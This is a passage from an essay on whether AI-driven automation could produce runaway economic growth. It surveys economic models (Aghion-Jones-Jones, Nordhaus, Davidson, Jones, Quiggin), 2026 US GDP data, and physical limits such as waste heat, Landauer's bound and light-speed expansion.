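Wages are the only cost in this example, so office work also shrinks as a share of spending. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. In the classic case, farmers in rich countries have become so productive that they make up a tiny part of the workforce, and doubling their productivity again would add little to total output.

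The ceiling on output depends on how much of the work becomes free. If it were 90%, output could rise tenfold, and if it were 99%, a hundredfold. It also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between the two kinds of work. Fixed proportions mean a σ of zero. If half the work becomes free and workers can move to the rest, output can rise at most fourfold when σ is 0.5 and about a thousandfold when it is 0.9. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. (The ceilings for AI research were lower because a surplus researcher can't turn into a chip.)

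### Almost everything, or everything

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) worked out when automation leads to a runaway in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In one of their simulations, tasks are complements, and each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. After a few centuries, machines do almost all the tasks. Yet growth settles at about 2% a year, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and scarce.

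Full automation gives a very different result from 99.9% automation. The three economists distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, which is a finite-time singularity. Their main cases are these:

- If machines do all the work of producing goods and technology keeps improving at a steady rate, the result is Type I. Machines make more machines, so a shortage of workers no longer holds output back, and better technology speeds up the whole process. The growth rate itself then rises exponentially.
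- If machines do all the research but people still produce the goods, the result can be Type II. The equation is dA/dt = KA^φ, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, and technology becomes infinite in finite time if φ is above zero.
- If σ is exactly 1, a Type II explosion is possible even though people keep some of the tasks.

In Jones's equation for research, φ is 1 − b, where b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimated b at 3.1 for the whole US economy, which makes φ about −2. With that value, automating research alone would not lead to infinity, and technology would end up growing slightly more slowly than a straight line. But if machines took over production as well, the same equations would reach infinity for any b, because the machines doing the research would also be multiplying themselves. (This ignores wear and tear.)

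Aghion and colleagues also point out that if σ were above 1 in research, accumulating machines would cause an explosion even without further automation. Companies have accumulated machines for two centuries without such an explosion, which is a reason to think that people and machines have so far been complements.

### Six tests

If a runaway were approaching, early signs should appear in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final journal version 2021), Nordhaus set out six tests for such signs and applied them to the United States. His argument starts from the observation that digital products can't replace goods such as food. Growth runs away only if information can replace labour, energy and materials easily enough.

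He illustrated this with a simulation in which the number of workers is constant, computers and software improve by 10% a year, and σ is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes explosive after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the economy accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. It accelerates because computers gradually make up a larger share of the inputs to production, which is the reverse of the cost disease.

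Nordhaus put the start of a singularity at growth of 20% a year. The tests gave these results:

| Sign of an approaching runaway | Result | Time until 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace labour easily (σ above 1) | ambiguous, σ is about 1 | |
| Productivity growth is rising | no | |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | yes | about 100 years |
| The capital stock grows ever faster relative to output | no | |
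| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | yes | more than 100 years |
| Productivity is surging outside the computer industry, which would reveal unmeasured gains | no | |

Two of the six tests pass, and both put the event around 2100 or later. The first date assumes that capital's share of US income keeps rising as it had since 2000, by almost half a percentage point a year. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when that share reaches about 80%, which at that rate would happen in 2100, give or take 20 years.

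The failed tests are good evidence that no runaway was under way by 2015, roughly when the data end. The projected dates are much less well supported, because Nordhaus measured how well past machines replaced people. A σ of 1 for lathes and spreadsheets is little evidence about a machine that can do an entire job. If AI learned to do many entire jobs within a few years, σ itself would change, and the straight-line projection would no longer be reliable.

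### Explosive growth or weak links?

The case for a sudden change comes from the longer history of growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as world output growing more than 30% a year, which doubles it every 2.6 years. Output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, while growth in world output has accelerated over 10,000 years. Davidson explains both facts by the demographic transition, after which higher output no longer led to a larger population. Machines that could do everything workers do would let higher output expand the workforce again.

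Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the objections to this idea in 2023, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further on step 5 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect that AI capable of doing research will produce a century's worth of technological progress within a few years, including new medicines and weapons.

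Charles Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, thinks an acceleration is a real possibility but expects it to be slowed by "weak links", complementary tasks that hold back the rest. He notes that an ordinary desk computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. At the US growth rate of roughly 2% a year, people become about 2.7 times as productive over fifty years.

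The economist John Quiggin (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Singularity has been postponed*, which reprints his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. The book took six weeks to reach Quiggin from the United States, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, even though anyone could by then download whole shelves of text in minutes. He wrote that technological change outside computing had "slowed to a crawl", giving the example that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier.

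Those examples are two decades old, and medicine at least has since produced messenger-RNA vaccines and effective weight-loss drugs. His subtitle puts superhuman AI 20 years away, which is hard to reconcile with AI systems that have already solved problems the best mathematicians could not. But his economic argument doesn't depend on that date. In a later post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he asks how demand for computing responds when its price falls. For decades, the amount people buy has risen roughly in proportion to the fall in price, so information technology's share of the economy has hardly changed.

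If computing has a constant 5% share of the economy and its productivity doubles every two years, it adds about 1.7 percentage points to growth every year. That contribution is large but never rises, so fast exponential progress in computing produces ordinary exponential growth in the economy overall. If computing's share shrinks, its contribution fades, as farming's did. If the share keeps rising, computing comes to dominate the economy, as in Nordhaus's simulation. Quiggin thinks it somewhat more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

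Both sides could accept the model of Aghion and colleagues. They disagree about whether and how soon machines will take over the last essential tasks. Some of those tasks need robots, which factories have to build, and others mainly take time. A new drug usually spends six or seven years in human trials. Even if AI made everything before the trials instantaneous, patients would still have to wait for the results. Better predictions might persuade regulators to accept shorter trials, but nobody can observe a drug's ten-year effects in one year.

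The weak-links argument is about total output, but people care about other things too. Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform broad sectors of the economy and greatly raise living standards while overall growth stays slow. If AI made legal advice or private tuition nearly free, many people's lives would improve even if most spending moved to housing and nursing. Some of step 5 could therefore come true without a runaway in output.

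### One good quarter

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% across nonfarm businesses but only 0.3% in manufacturing.

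One quarter's growth shows very little, because the rate has varied between 0.1% and 4.3% since the start of 2025, according to a chart by Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, and its next estimate is due on 23 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* shows that output per hour rose over the year to the third quarter at close to its average pace since the 1940s.

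Much of the pickup in growth came from faster investment. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not its computers later make anyone more productive, so the growth figures so far are better evidence of spending on AI than of what AI does for the economy.

They don't show that a runaway has failed to start, either. If the economy's underlying growth rate had just begun to double every five years, from 2%, it would be 2.3% after one year, a change only a third the size of the latest revision. Companies also take time to reorganise their work around a new technology. But Kurzweil's supporters have been waiting a long time for faster growth. From 2002 to 2024, US growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and, because of the recovery from the pandemic, in 2021, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*.

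### The heat of growth

Even an economy without bottlenecks would have to obey the laws of physics. In 2011 the physicist Tom Murphy calculated what would happen if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, a rate he chose because it gives a tenfold increase every century. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, which requires a warmer surface.

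People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), while the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the Earth's average temperature is 15°C and nothing else about the climate changes, the waste heat alone would have these effects:

| Years from now | Energy use, terawatts | Average surface temperature |
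|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 15.1°C |
| 200 | 2,000 | 16°C |
| 300 | 20,000 | 26°C |
| 400 | 200,000 | 94°C |

Murphy likewise found that the oceans would boil in roughly 400 years. Clean energy doesn't avoid the problem, because a fusion reactor releases heat just as a coal plant does. Solar panels mostly redirect heat that sunlight would have brought anyway, but at this rate of growth people would need all the sunlight the Earth absorbs within about 380 years.

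The usual reply is that output can grow without using more energy. Nordhaus notes that the energy needed for a calculation fell by a factor of roughly ten trillion between ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s, and a modern desktop. But this improvement also has a limit, because erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature, as the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. The desktop in Nordhaus's comparison uses 2.6 billion times that much energy per calculation, so efficiency could double at most 31 more times if each calculation erased a single bit. Real calculations erase many bits, so fewer doublings remain. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle escape Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

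It is less clear whether the rest of the economy can follow computing. Garrett (2013), in *Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth*, treats civilization as a physical system and assumes a fixed ratio between its accumulated wealth and its energy use. If that ratio holds, wealth cannot grow without more energy, even as efficiency improves. This is a much stronger claim than most economists accept, since rich countries have increased their output for decades with little growth in energy use. But heating a house or lifting a load of steel takes a minimum amount of energy that software cannot eliminate.

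### Faster computers and more distant stars

Physics also limits how fast a computer can be. In 2000 Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to perform at most 4E/h operations a second, where h is Planck's constant. If the computer converted all its mass into energy for computing, it could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. It would be far hotter than the centre of the Sun, so Lloyd's figure is an upper bound rather than a speed anyone could design for.

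A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 simple calculations a second. If each counts as one operation, Lloyd's limit is 119 doublings away, and performance that doubled every two years would reach it in about 240 years.

People could build more computers instead of faster ones, but that has a limit too, because any civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy. The universe's expansion is speeding up and carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated in 2004 that this allows a civilization to process no more than about 10^120 bits. They concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than about 600 years anywhere in the universe. A factor of 10^120 is about 400 doublings, which take 600 years at 18 months each.

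Expansion into space could not sustain exponential growth in resources indefinitely, because nothing travels faster than light. After t years, settlers can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. The volume of that sphere grows as the cube of t, so its annual growth rate is 3/t, which is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Energy use that grew by 2.3% a year would match the Sun's entire output in about 1,330 years and that of 100 billion Suns, roughly a galaxy's worth, 1,100 years later, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy.

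### How many doublings are left?

Because of these limits, no physical quantity can become infinite in a finite time, and exponential growth cannot last forever. Supporters of the accelerating-change argument can reply, as Kurzweil did in 2001, that the limits are too distant to matter.

The reply is reasonable for computing, because a hundred doublings would be several times as many as the industry has achieved. But cost may stop progress long before physical limits do, as it did with airliners.

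The reply works less well for energy, since faster growth brings a limit closer. The number of doublings that remain is fixed, but the time they take is not:

| Limit on energy use | Doublings left | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 3°C | 8 | 240 | 21 |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 12.6 | 380 | 33 |
| The Sun's total output | 44 | 1,330 | 117 |

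If energy use rose in proportion to output, explosive growth would overheat the planet in about two decades. To continue, the economy would have to use energy far more efficiently or move much of its industry into space. But output would already have doubled eight times before the planet overheated, a 256-fold increase, compared with a rise of only about a hundredfold since 1820.
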